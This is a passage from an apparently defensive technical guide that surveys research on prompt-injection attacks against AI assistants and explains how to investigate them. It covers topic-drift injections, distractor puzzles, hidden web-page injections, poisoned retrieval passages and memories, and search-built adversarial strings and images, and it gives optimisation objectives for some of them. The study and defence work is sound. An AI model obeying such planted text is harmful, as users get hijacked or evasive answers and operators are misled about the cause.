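| Control characters before the instruction | 44.00 | 9.22 | 12.67 |
| Faked reply | 63.44 | 9.78 | 26.78 |
| Several of these combined | 98.33 | 16.22 | 17.33 |
| Gradual change of subject | 100.00 | 61.89 | 98.56 |

The 100% figure includes every answer that contained the material the attacker wanted, even if it also answered the user's question. It therefore covers both full hijacks and partial ones, such as a correct land area for Jacksonville followed by a coffee advertisement.

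Defences that retrain the model gave uneven results. SecAlign trains a model to prefer its user's instruction to a planted one. With this defence, the gradual attack succeeded 0.44% of the time on Llama3-8B but 90.67% of the time on the closely related Llama3.1-8B, so a defence that works on one model may not work on its successor.

Why does an abrupt change of subject so often fail? The researchers offer two measurements. One is the average surprise of the injected instruction, given everything before it:

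−(1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | all earlier tokens),

where t₁ to tₙ are the instruction's tokens. An order to write a coffee advertisement is improbable straight after a paragraph about a city in Florida, and less so after a conversation that has drifted towards coffee. The other measurement uses attention scores, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens as it computes the next one. The researchers divided the average score on the injected instruction by the average score on the user's. Attacks with a higher ratio succeeded more often, and the gradual change of subject had the highest ratio of all. After an abrupt order, the model kept more of its attention on the user's question and often just answered it. These are correlations. They fit the explanation well but don't prove that either quantity makes a model give way.

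Against GPT-4o, plain overrides succeeded 78.7% of the time in Chen and Yao's study and 42.89% of the time in *TopicAttack*. The most likely reason for the difference is that Chen and Yao put the override in the user's own message, while *TopicAttack* put it in a document. The tasks also differed, and repeating a sentence is easier than carrying out a new assignment, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

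### Puzzles that absorb the reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an attacker can try to divert that reasoning too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, inserted an irrelevant puzzle and an instruction tied to it into the user's prompt. In one example, a model has to judge which of two answers is better. One answer contains a hard maths problem and a demand that the model, if it solves the problem, give that answer a higher score.

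The puzzles ranged from competition mathematics and coding to logic grids, bracket matching and simple sums. An attack counted as successful when a model failed a main task it had done correctly before the insertion. The control was the average result of four ordinary injections without puzzles, including plain overrides and faked replies. The table shows percentage accuracy on a general-knowledge test and, in brackets, the average number of tokens written.

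| Model | No attack | Maths puzzle | Coding puzzle | Ordinary injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0 (887) | 88.2 (845) | 87.2 (955) | 88.9 (708) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 (941) | under 1 (4,928) | under 1 (4,739) | under 1 (542) |
| Deepseek-Llama-8B | 63.2 (1,585) | 45.2 (3,687) | 17.1 (10,601) | 50.4 (1,044) |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.0 (1,790) | 3.45 (3,090) | 12.8 (4,023) | 1.56 (927) |

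Ordinary injections reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-8B as much as puzzles did, so the puzzle itself can't explain their loss. Of the models in this table, only Deepseek-Llama-8B lost much more accuracy to a puzzle than to an ordinary injection. The puzzle's difficulty also mattered little, since simple sums brought DeepSeek-R1's accuracy below 1% too. The puzzles did clearly affect output length. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about nine times as many tokens with a maths puzzle as with an ordinary injection, so this attack partly resembles the exhaustion attack.

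The final answer may not show that the model was distracted. Zhang and colleagues had another model classify the distracted cases. In 75% of DeepSeek-R1's cases, the model worked on the puzzle in its reasoning but didn't mention it in its answer, compared with 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The user sees a plausible but wrong reply, which an operator could easily put down to an ordinary mistake. Anyone who can read the reasoning should do so, and an unexplained jump in its length is worth investigating even when the answers look normal.

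Training on about 5,100 examples of tasks done correctly despite a distractor, and on 1,500 pairs of good and bad responses, raised Qwen-3-8B's accuracy under attack from about 4% to 57.8%. Deepseek-Llama-8B improved less, from about 30% to 39%.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*, from April 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and its successors resist most well-known attacks, but that challenging a reasoning model with a puzzle still works well. According to the post, an image generated by ChatGPT got Opus 4.7 to save false memories for future chats.

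### What people plant in web pages

Laboratory attacks are weak evidence of what an assistant is likely to encounter. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They added pages from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet. People then checked the 31,206 matches, in groups of similar matches, to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. That left 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages.

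The 1.2 billion URLs yielded 12,075 of these injections, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. The rest came from targeted searches, so they can't be used to estimate how common injections are. About two thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already carried an injection then. The practice may also be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

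Of the injections found, 99% are plain overrides, partly because the search used a list of override phrases. The count of injections is a minimum, since the search would have missed gradual changes of subject that avoid the usual wording, most instructions in languages other than English, and any instructions in images.

People copy one another's wording, and 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common template, used in 3,504 injections, is an instruction to return random numbers. Others are instructions to write a story on a set topic (1,463), repeat the same string without end (1,023), or write an editorial on a set topic (998).

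The demands for stories and editorials, which together make up 16% of the collection, most closely resemble the lighthouse assistant. But all the demands for stories appear on two websites and all those for editorials on twelve, so a few people may have written them all.

Whether to call any of this an attack depends on what its author wanted, and here the coding needs care. Khodayari and colleagues placed 8,469 injections in a class they call garbage injection, meaning orders to produce corrupted output such as random strings or repeated nonsense. They list the class as offensive. But they let one injection carry several labels, and many do:

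| Purpose, as coded | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disruption, including 8,469 cases of garbage injection | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Identifying bots | 3,096 |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

These figures add up to 20,249, nearly 5,000 more than the number of injections. The demand for random numbers shows how the purposes overlap. It fits the description of garbage injection, but a published example under data protection opens with the same demand, then says that anyone who trains a model on the site's content gives up their own intellectual property. Whoever wrote it was clearly trying to deter AI companies. The paper doesn't give a purpose for each template, so it doesn't show what the stories and editorials were meant to do.

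Other evidence also suggests that much of the garbage is aimed at bots. Site operators put 78% of the injections in their own pages, and only 1.4% came from visitors' comments and similar sources. The researchers judged that garbage injections target scrapers, search engines and agents that carry out tasks, but did not list customer-support assistants. A bank's assistant would read such text only by accident, when a customer asked about the page.

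### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues drew 100 distinct injections from their collection, each with a page that contained it, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, making 5,200 runs, and people checked each result. They counted a run as compliant if the model followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page.

| Group | Runs | Complied | Pointed out the injection |
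|---|---|---|---|
| Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium models | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large open models | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed models (GPT-5.4 and Seed 2.0 Mini) | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The format mattered at least as much as the model. Compliance was 3.9% when software had stripped the page to plain text (8.0% among the small models), 1.1% for both the full HTML and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it, and 0.2% for the raw server response. Stripping a page to plain text removes the HTML comment tags and styles that mark a sentence as hidden, so it looks like any other sentence.

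Some of the difference comes from failed runs, since many raw responses and HTML pages were too long for the model's context. Without those runs, compliance is still only about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for raw responses, so most of their advantage over plain text remains. The comparison may even understate this advantage, because converting a page to plain text removes instructions in headers or comments. Among the instructions that remained in the plain text, the compliance rate was probably higher than 3.9%.

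In six runs the model recognised the injection but followed it anyway. In one it switched to German, and in others it warned about the page but still returned the output specified in the injection. An assistant's warning can therefore help detect an attack, but it doesn't prove that the attack failed.

The test covers a single task with no conversation before or after it. It leaves out the system prompts, tools and safeguards of a real assistant, which could make the assistant more or less likely to follow injected instructions. It also counts obedience to every sort of instruction, including changes of language or style, so 4.2% is not the rate of topic hijacking in small models. The injections were mostly static, copied sentences, and the *TopicAttack* results suggest that a determined attacker would succeed more often.

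### How current models fare

AI companies now publish in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, figures on how well their models resist these attacks. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the results depend heavily on the conditions. VentureBeat reports that an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

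The success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, but it would have been nearly 100% if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success. This suggests that the attack fails in some scenarios however often it is repeated, and eventually succeeds in others. An attacker who plants text in a busy page gets a new attempt with every visitor, so the single-attempt rate can badly understate the risk.

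Later models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results from Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8. In 129 scenarios with a web browser, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded.

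A score of zero in 129 scenarios still has a margin of error. If the scenarios were independent and the true success rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)¹²⁹, which is still 5% when p is 2.3%. The result is therefore consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 2%. Future attackers may also use methods that the scenarios don't include. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar caution about its own alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

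According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses. Indirect attacks, which put instructions in emails, web pages, files or tool responses, succeeded more often, at 3.77% for Sol, and 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, its sister models. These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, so they don't give the chance that a particular customer's assistant will go wrong.

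These results also don't measure topic hijacks. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) explain in *Will the User Ever Know?* that the standard test for agents counts an attack as successful whenever the injected action runs, even if the user still gets a normal answer. A topic hijack succeeds only if the answer itself goes wrong, and a model might be better or worse at resisting that. The trend is still encouraging for anyone running a recent model from a large company. An operator who chose a small open model to save money is in a much weaker position, particularly if the software feeds it plain text.

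### Where to look

The best evidence is the exact text that reached the model, if the software kept it. A visit to the page in a browser is a poor substitute, because 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found are invisible there. The page may also have changed. When they went back in January 2026 to the injections embedded in page elements, about three months after the crawl, 34% had gone. A site can even serve one version to AI systems and another to everyone else. So an investigator should save a copy of what the assistant fetched before doing anything else, and then go through the places where people hide instructions:

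- **Response headers**, the lines a server sends ahead of the page. They held 7,887 of the 15,387 injections, nearly all in two non-standard fields named X-AI and X-LLM. Neither the displayed page nor its HTML contains them. They matter only if the assistant's software passes headers to the model, which is worth finding out first.
- **Structured data**, mostly blocks of JSON that describe the page to search engines (1,996).
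- **Comments** in the HTML or in scripts (675).
- **Metadata**, such as page titles and the descriptions that messaging apps use for link previews (221). An assistant that reads only the preview can still pick these up.
- **Page elements**, such as ordinary paragraphs (4,608). Of these, 2,703 were on the page but invisible, and only 236 were in plain view.

Authors who hid text in a page element mostly gave it nearly the same colour as the background, covered it with something else, placed it outside the visible area or shrank it to almost nothing. Many combined several of these methods. A simple way to find such text is to extract all the words from the page's code, remove those a browser displays, and read the rest. Plenty of it will be harmless, since collapsed menus and labels for screen readers are also hidden.

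Developers should separately test the step that flattens pages to plain text by giving it a page with a harmless marked sentence in each of the places above and checking which sentences come out. Flattening usually removes comments and markup, but text hidden only by styling can survive and then looks no different from the rest. Developers can remove hidden elements before flattening a page, or give the model a structured snapshot instead.

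Searching for well-known override phrases is easy and will find copied templates, but it will miss a carefully written attack. To find one, someone has to read the text and look for a dialogue between a user and an assistant where none belongs, a passage that drifts from the page's subject, or a puzzle that nobody asked about. Emails, uploaded files, tool output and document stores need the same reading, although text in a document store has no effect until the assistant retrieves it.

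A planted sentence may not have caused the fault, because most models seldom follow one. An investigator can test this by repeating the customer's question in new conversations, some with the original saved copy and some with the sentence deleted from it. Each version needs many runs, because an instruction that works one time in 25 will have no effect in any of ten runs about two thirds of the time.

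## Checking retrieved documents and saved memories

A planted sentence in a document store is easier to find if you know how the assistant's software picks a few passages out of thousands or millions.

1. Before anyone asks anything, software cuts the documents into passages, often of about 100 tokens. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
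2. When a customer asks a question, the same model turns the question into a vector.
3. The software compares that vector with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. The k passages with the highest scores go into the context, and the language model answers from them. Five is a common choice for k.

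In symbols, for a question q and a store D, the software fetches

R(q, D) = the k items d in D with the highest S(E(q), E(d)),

where E is the embedding model and S the similarity measure. The score takes no account of who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

*One Pic is All it Takes* (Shereen, Ristea and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work to name two conditions a planted item must meet. The retrieval condition is that the software fetches the item for the questions the attacker cares about. The generation condition is that the item, once in the context, makes the model give the attacker's chosen response. Attackers often write an item in two halves, one for each condition.

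### Documents that block one question

The simplest way to meet the retrieval condition is to copy the question into the document. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) did this in *Machine Against the RAG*, and over 97% of their documents reached the top five results. They called the attack jamming and the planted document a blocker, because the document stops the assistant from answering that question.

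A program wrote the other half of the blocker, starting from 50 exclamation marks. In each round, it picked one position and tried 32 random tokens there, placing each version of the document in the store and asking the assistant the question. It kept the version whose answer was closest to a chosen refusal, such as a statement that the context held too little information. The attacker therefore only needs to ask questions and edit one document, without knowing which models the assistant uses.

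On six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the blockers prevented answers to between 28% and 73% of the questions that the assistant had answered before. Llama-2-7B was the easiest to jam, although it was rated the least toxic of the small models compared on a standard benchmark. Shafran and colleagues suggest that training a model to avoid harmful answers also makes it more likely to refuse, which jamming exploits. Blockers built for these models prevented answers to at most 13% of questions on eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Blockers built directly against GPT-4o prevented an answer to one of ten test questions.

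All these models are out of date, but two findings still help with diagnosis. The software never fetched a blocker for any question except the one it targeted, so a customer with one jammed question could get normal answers to everything else. Rewording the question reduced the attack's success rate to 16% or less, so an investigator can reword the failing question and see whether the answer comes back. If it does, that only hints at an attack, because rewording turned an unanswered question into an answered one in 6% to 10% of cases even without an attack.

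Jamming is not a topic hijack. It produces a refusal, and it affects one request.

### One item close to many questions

To disturb unrelated requests, a single item has to lie close to all of them. Suppose that three customers ask a bank about fees, cards and mortgages, and that each vector has four numbers. The first number reflects what the questions have in common, such as being short requests for help, and the other three reflect their subjects:

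- fees question: (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)
- cards question: (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0)
- mortgage question: (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and each number rarely has such a clear meaning on its own. Every vector in this example has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of the numbers in the same position.

The bank's help page on fees, written as plain statements, might have the vector (0, 1, 0, 0). It scores 0.6 with the fees question and 0 with the others. A planted item at (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.8 with all three questions, so it ranks above the right page for each one, even though it covers none of their subjects.

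Now suppose that the bank rewrites its pages as questions and answers, which moves the fees page to (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and the other two pages likewise. These are the scores for any of the three questions:

| Style of the bank's pages | Right page | Each wrong page | Planted item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Questions and answers | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The planted item now ranks second for every question, so it enters the context only if the assistant reads more than one page. Researchers call an item that lies near unusually many others a hub, and the tendency of some items to be hubs "hubness".

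Shereen and colleagues tried to build a hub out of a picture. They attacked assistants that store document pages as screenshots, which preserve charts and layout. The attacker adds one picture to the store, an ordinary page with each pixel changed by at most 8 steps out of 255. A program adjusts the pixels to lower

L = 2·L_R + L_G,

where L_R falls as the picture's vector moves towards the attacker's questions, and L_G falls as the model's answers approach the attacker's text. This requires full access to both the embedding model and the model that writes the answers.

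The universal version of the attack uses one picture to target every possible question, and the picture was meant to make the assistant answer "I will not reply to you!" The researchers tuned it on 80 questions and tested it on 20 others, with a store of 1,000 pages. With CLIP, a popular embedding model not designed for document search, the picture ranked first for 90% to 98% of the new questions. With ColPali and GME, two models trained for document search, it never ranked first and reached the top five for only 5% to 19% of them. When it was the only picture in the context, the assistant nearly always gave the intended refusal.

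The researchers attribute the difference partly to CLIP putting picture vectors in one region and text vectors in another. Every genuine page therefore lies some way from every question, much like the bank's pages of plain statements. ColPali and GME leave hardly any gap between pictures and text. ColPali also compares a question with a page piece by piece, and when the researchers replaced its similarity measure with a simple average, the picture came first for 25% of questions. Even without an attacker, CLIP performed worse than the other two, putting a right page first for 21% of questions, against 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME.

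In the basic targeted version, the attacker tunes the picture to a single question so that the assistant gives a false answer written by GPT-4o. This is easier to achieve. The picture ranked first in 40% to 80% of runs even with ColPali and GME, and the software never retrieved it for unrelated questions. The assistant's answer is false but on the right subject, which is a different problem from off-task output. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, plant pairs of pictures and text for the same purpose, for example to make an assistant identify the White House as Buckingham Palace.

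A universal attack on a good retriever is hard with one planted item, but an attacker can plant more. In *UniC-RAG*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 100 texts against 500 questions. They grouped similar questions, about five to a group, and built one text for each group. A program tuned the first half of each text, 50 tokens long, to raise its average similarity to the questions in the group. The second half was the same plain instruction in all 100 texts. The attacker needs the embedding model's parameters but doesn't need to see the database. The table gives percentages of the 500 questions, with Llama-3-8B writing the answers.

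| Dataset | Planted text in the top 5 | Success with 5 passages | Success with 20 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 94.2 | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| HotpotQA | 99.6 | 90.8 | 92.2 |
| MS-MARCO | 84.4 | 73.2 | 78.0 |
| Wikipedia | 87.6 | 68.2 | 77.0 |

The Wikipedia database held nearly 48 million passages, so the planted texts made up about two in a million. Fetching more passages helped the attacker because more of the planted texts could be retrieved. It made jamming less effective because the extra passages diluted the single planted document. Going from five passages to ten reduced jamming's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 66% to 51%.

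In these tests, the instruction was to tell users that they had reached an access limit and should visit a certain website. An attack succeeded if the website's address appeared anywhere in the answer, so a correct answer with the address added counted, as did an off-task reply containing only the message. Geng and colleagues also tested attacks meant to make the model refuse to answer. On HotpotQA, these succeeded for about 85% of questions with five passages and for 94% to 98% with twenty.

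This attack has a wide reach because it uses many texts. An operator who finds and deletes one of them may fix the answers to only about five questions.

### Fluent answers that commit to nothing

A refusal at least shows the customer that something has gone wrong. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe an attack called DEJA that causes a less obvious problem, which they call a soft failure. In their example, a user asks about the origin of the song "Hotel California". The assistant discusses the song and mentions conflicting accounts, but never commits to an answer.

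The planted document starts with the question, continues with a passage that leads into the subject, and ends with material that casts doubt on any answer. A language model writes everything after the question and selects from six ways to create doubt, including invented disagreements between authorities, made-up confidentiality rules, and claims that the answer depends on the user's circumstances.

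A search then improves the doubtful material over as many as ten rounds. In each round, a second model scores the resulting answers for usefulness from 1 (an open refusal) to 5 (a precise answer). The search aims for 3, since a lower score would bring the assistant close to refusing. It ranks a version whose answer scores u by

F = 1 / (D(u) + 0.01),

where D(u) is the distance between u and 3, multiplied by 1.5 if u is above 3.5. Answers that score from 2.0 to 3.5 count as soft failures, and anything lower counts as a refusal. Here are some of the results in per cent:

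| Dataset | Model | Soft failures | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama-2-7B | 92.27 | 0.97 |
| Natural Questions | Mistral-7B | 81.76 | 0.00 |
| FiQA (financial advice) | Llama-2-7B | 98.47 | 0.00 |
| HotpotQA (several steps of reasoning) | Llama-2-7B | 79.91 | 13.67 |

Zhang and colleagues used only questions that the assistant had answered well before the attack, which left 69 of 100 for the first row. They also made room for an extra passage, so the planted document did not push out an honest one. The assistant therefore still had the passages it had used to answer well, and the planted text made it hedge. The results depend on how the scoring model distinguished vague answers from useful ones, although a check by four graduate students supported its scores.

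The checks that expose a blocker work poorly here. With a different embedding model, rewording the questions reduced soft failures on Natural Questions only from 96.74% to 91.30%. Fetching ten passages instead of four didn't help either. Filters for unnatural wording often miss the planted text because it is fluent. One planted document often spoiled three to five related questions.

The attacks lead to quite different outcomes:

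| Attack | What the assistant says | Kind of outcome | Reach of one planted item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | It lacks information or can't safely answer | Refusal | One question |
| One Pic, universal | The same short refusal every time | Refusal | Nearly every question with CLIP, few with better retrievers |
| One Pic, targeted at one question | A false answer on the right subject | Misinformation | One question |
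| UniC-RAG, link message | A notice about an access limit | Off-task text, or a partial hijack if the real answer is there too | About five similar questions |
| UniC-RAG, denial of service | It can't help | Refusal | About five similar questions |
| DEJA | Relevant background without a conclusion | Evasion | Often three to five related questions |

None of these studies made an assistant write at length about another subject, and only the link messages come close to a topic hijack. An attacker could put an instruction to discuss lighthouses into the second half of a UniC-RAG text, but the attack would work only if the model followed it. The answering models in all four studies were mostly small, and many are now old. The results are therefore better evidence that planted items can reach the context than that a current model would follow them.

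### Saved memories

A saved memory may not have to meet the retrieval condition. In the version of ChatGPT that Rehberger examined in 2024, the model saved notes about the user with a built-in tool, and the software added them to the end of the system prompt in later chats, so they were in the context whatever the user asked. Some other assistants search their memories for relevant ones, so a planted note must rank high enough to be retrieved, like any other passage.

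In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, Rehberger planted such notes through a document in a connected Google Drive, an uploaded image, and a web page. The web page failed at first, but it worked a few times when he combined the request to save a memory with a request to create an image, or delayed the save request until a later turn. He could add dozens of memories at once or delete everything the user had saved. OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not treat it as a security vulnerability.

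His maintenance demonstration used the same weakness. He planted a false memory that the user wanted every question answered with a maintenance notice. According to Embrace The Red, the visible sign of tampering was a small "Memory updated" message when ChatGPT saved the note. The result was a forced refusal, but a note like the bank customer's, about discussing only lighthouses, would produce a topic hijack in the same way.

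In September 2024 Rehberger showed that a planted memory could make the ChatGPT app for macOS keep sending a user's conversations to an attacker. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* reports that OpenAI fixed the app. The fix stopped the theft, but Futurism quotes Rehberger as saying that a website or untrusted document could still store arbitrary memories.

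More than a year later, the security firm Tenable planted memories through ChatGPT's web browsing. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how an attacker could leave instructions in the comments on a blog or news site. ChatGPT used a separate model without access to the user's memories to read web pages, but this did not stop the attack. The attack was one of seven vulnerabilities and techniques that Tenable disclosed in November 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reported that OpenAI had fixed some of them by then, and SecurityWeek noted that others still worked against GPT-5. In January 2026, the security firm Radware planted lasting instructions through emails and attachments, according to Aviatrix.

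Newer models are still vulnerable to false memories. Promptfoo's *Hidden in Memory* (2026) summarises a study that lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among the affected models. The study measured separately whether the assistant saved the false memory, whether it retrieved the memory in a later session, and whether the memory then changed its behaviour. An attack can fail at any of these steps, so a high rate of saving doesn't imply a high rate of harm. Laboratory conditions can also inflate success rates. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that an attack called MINJA planted memories over 95% of the time and succeeded over 70% of the time on three older models, but adds that a later paper attributed these rates to idealised conditions.

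Coding agents keep their memories in files. Daniel Vaughan (2026) describes tests of Claude Code and Codex in which the most capable models refused to carry out a planted instruction but left it in the memory file, where the next session would read it again. A memory file can therefore contain a planted instruction even when the agent answers normally.

Most of this work concerns stolen data or manipulated actions. It shows that outsiders could still write to some assistants' memories in 2026, but it doesn't show how often they could keep a current assistant off topic.

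### Finding the item responsible

The software should log each question, the exact passages and memories added to the context, and their sources and similarity scores, because the document or memory store can change later.

If many unrelated questions fail, the first thing to look for is a hub. Staff can send a set of everyday questions through the retriever and count how many times it fetches each passage. This is cheap because it needs no answers from the language model. With m questions, k passages per question and n passages in the store, the average count is

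mk / n.

If a system retrieves five passages for each of 500 questions from a store of 10,000, each passage is retrieved 0.25 times on average. A passage that turns up for 60 questions about fees, cards and mortgages is therefore worth reading. It may still be harmless, since a page of contact details or a general list of common questions can also resemble many requests.

The count will miss narrower attacks. The retriever fetched Shafran and colleagues' blockers for no question but their own, and each UniC-RAG text was built for a handful of similar ones. When only a few questions fail, it is better to start with the passages fetched for those questions. If k is five, there are only five suspects, and a remove-and-retry search can test them all:

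1. Ask the failing question again with the logged context unchanged, to confirm that the fault recurs.
2. Take one passage out of the context and ask again in a new conversation. Then put it back and take out the next.
3. If the answer recovers without a certain passage, read that passage and search the store for others with the same source or the same wording.
4. Save copies, delete the suspect passages from the live store, and ask the question through the whole system.

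Each version of the context needs several runs, as in the test of a single planted sentence. The last step is necessary because the retriever replaces the removed passage with the next one in its ranking, which may also be planted. In an attack like UniC-RAG, staff would have to repeat the search for other groups of questions.

Removing one passage at a time can fail to reveal the cause if the context contains two planted texts and either is enough to cause the fault. The investigator can instead test each passage on its own. Some defences similarly have the assistant answer from each document separately.

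Investigators should also decide beforehand what counts as recovery. After a soft failure, the new answer should state the fact the customer asked for, since even the failed answer was on topic. A useful clue is a passage that describes the matter as disputed or confidential when the other passages plainly give the answer.

The quickest way to test memories is to switch the feature off and ask again in a new chat. If the fault disappears, the investigator can save a copy of the memories, remove half of them, and switch the feature back on. If the fault returns, the bad memory is in the remaining half, and otherwise it is among those removed. Repeated halving finds one bad memory among 40 in at most six rounds. The investigator may then be able to trace it to a page or file by checking the chat in which the assistant saved it. That source also needs to be removed, because the assistant may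 otherwise save the same instruction the next time it reads it.

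## Checking for strings and images built by search

Some triggers contain no instruction to read, unlike planted overrides and poisoned memories. A program builds them by repeatedly making small changes to a string or an image and keeping the changes that move the model's output toward what the attacker wants. The result may look like scrambled code, an odd but grammatical sentence or an ordinary photograph, and a person can't tell what it does even by examining it closely.

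Such a trigger often works by changing the first few words of the answer. Suppose the bank's assistant would normally begin its answer about overdraft fees with "Our". If a string in the context makes a different opening far more likely, the model continues from that opening, and the rest of the answer may never mention fees.

### From trigger words to image hijacks

The idea is older than chat assistants. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings that cause the same error whatever text they accompany. Their search tries to find the trigger t with the lowest value of

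E_x [ L(ỹ, f(t ⊕ x)) ],

where x is an ordinary input, f is the model, ỹ is the output the attacker wants, and the loss L falls as the model gets closer to producing ỹ. E_x means the average over many inputs. The average is what makes the trigger universal, because a string that works on only one input scores badly.

In 2019, researchers cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% by adding three meaningless words to the start of each review. They also attacked GPT-2, an early text generator. They couldn't dictate its exact words, because a good language model continues whatever the user wrote, so they aimed for a kind of content. A six-token string built by search made GPT-2 produce racist text after unrelated, inoffensive openings, so a single string could steer its responses to different inputs towards one subject.

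Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, ran this kind of search on Llama-2-7B-chat. By changing only the target, they found strings that forced a fixed list of numbers, a refusal, or an immediate end to the reply. Another string raised the average reply length from 128 tokens to 6,019, most of it gibberish. An attacker can therefore use the same method for a topic hijack, a forced refusal or an exhaustion attack.

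Images give the search more room. A program that edits text has to jump from one whole token to another, but it can change a pixel by a tiny amount. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, adjusted the pixels of a picture to lower

Σ_c L(M(image, c), B(c)),

where c runs over a large set of written requests, M is a model that reads both images and text, and B(c) is the behaviour the attacker wants for request c. In the simplest case B(c) was always the same sentence, which told the user to download a guide from the attacker's website.

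They tuned the picture on 52,000 instructions and tested it on 1,000 others, counting only exact copies of the target sentence as successes. When each pixel could change by at most 2 steps out of 255, the attack never worked. At 4 steps it worked 94% of the time, and at 8 steps 99%. A text string built by search worked only 13.5% of the time, partly because the model usually printed the sentence and then added stray tokens. A picture that makes a model answer almost any request with the same irrelevant sentence meets the definition of a topic hijack, but this was shown only on LLaVA, a small open model from 2023.

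Bailey and colleagues found it harder to make an image that imitates a written instruction, such as one to answer as though the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. The image worked for 85% of the test questions when there was no limit on how much the pixels could change, but for only 5% when each could change by at most 8 steps. An attacker who wants varied, fluent paragraphs about lighthouses from a normal-looking photograph may have the same difficulty.

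Why does a picture that works with one question sometimes fail with the next? Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, compared the attention scores in both cases. When the attack carried over to a new question, the model kept most of its attention on the image as it wrote. When the attack failed, the question had regained its influence. So they added a penalty to the search:

max(0, r − A_image / A_text)²,

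where A_image and A_text are the average attention on the image's tokens and on the question's, and r was 1.5. The penalty disappears once the image gets at least one and a half times as much attention per token. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the attacker's reply to questions unrelated to the picture or to the question used in the search.

| Model | Ordinary search | With the attention penalty |
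|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.8% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 3.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.6% | 66.2% |

In a separate test on InternVL-2.5 with a refusal as the target, removing the penalty cut the success rate on unrelated questions from 99.6% to 14.0%. This is better evidence than the correlation in *TopicAttack*, because here the researchers intervened on attention. The attacker could change pixels by up to 16 steps and needed full access to the model.

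### An attack with no target

In every search so far, the attacker chose an output. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, asked whether a program could ruin a model's answers without anyone specifying how. Their method, EndoUT, works like this:

1. Give the model an ordinary instruction u and record ŷ, the first token it is most likely to write.
2. Add a candidate string z to the end of the instruction and measure how much less likely ŷ has become.
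3. Use that measurement as a reward to train a second, small model to propose better strings of up to 32 tokens.
4. Generate one candidate for each of 14,824 instructions, keep the one with the highest score, and add it unchanged to every test question.

The score is

r(z; u) = log [ P(ŷ | u) / P(ŷ | u ⊕ z) ].

If the string lowers the probability of the usual first token from 0.9 to 0.009, the ratio is 100 and the score is about 4.6. The winning strings scored between 33.4 and 62.1, so they made the usual opening practically impossible on the instruction used to find them.

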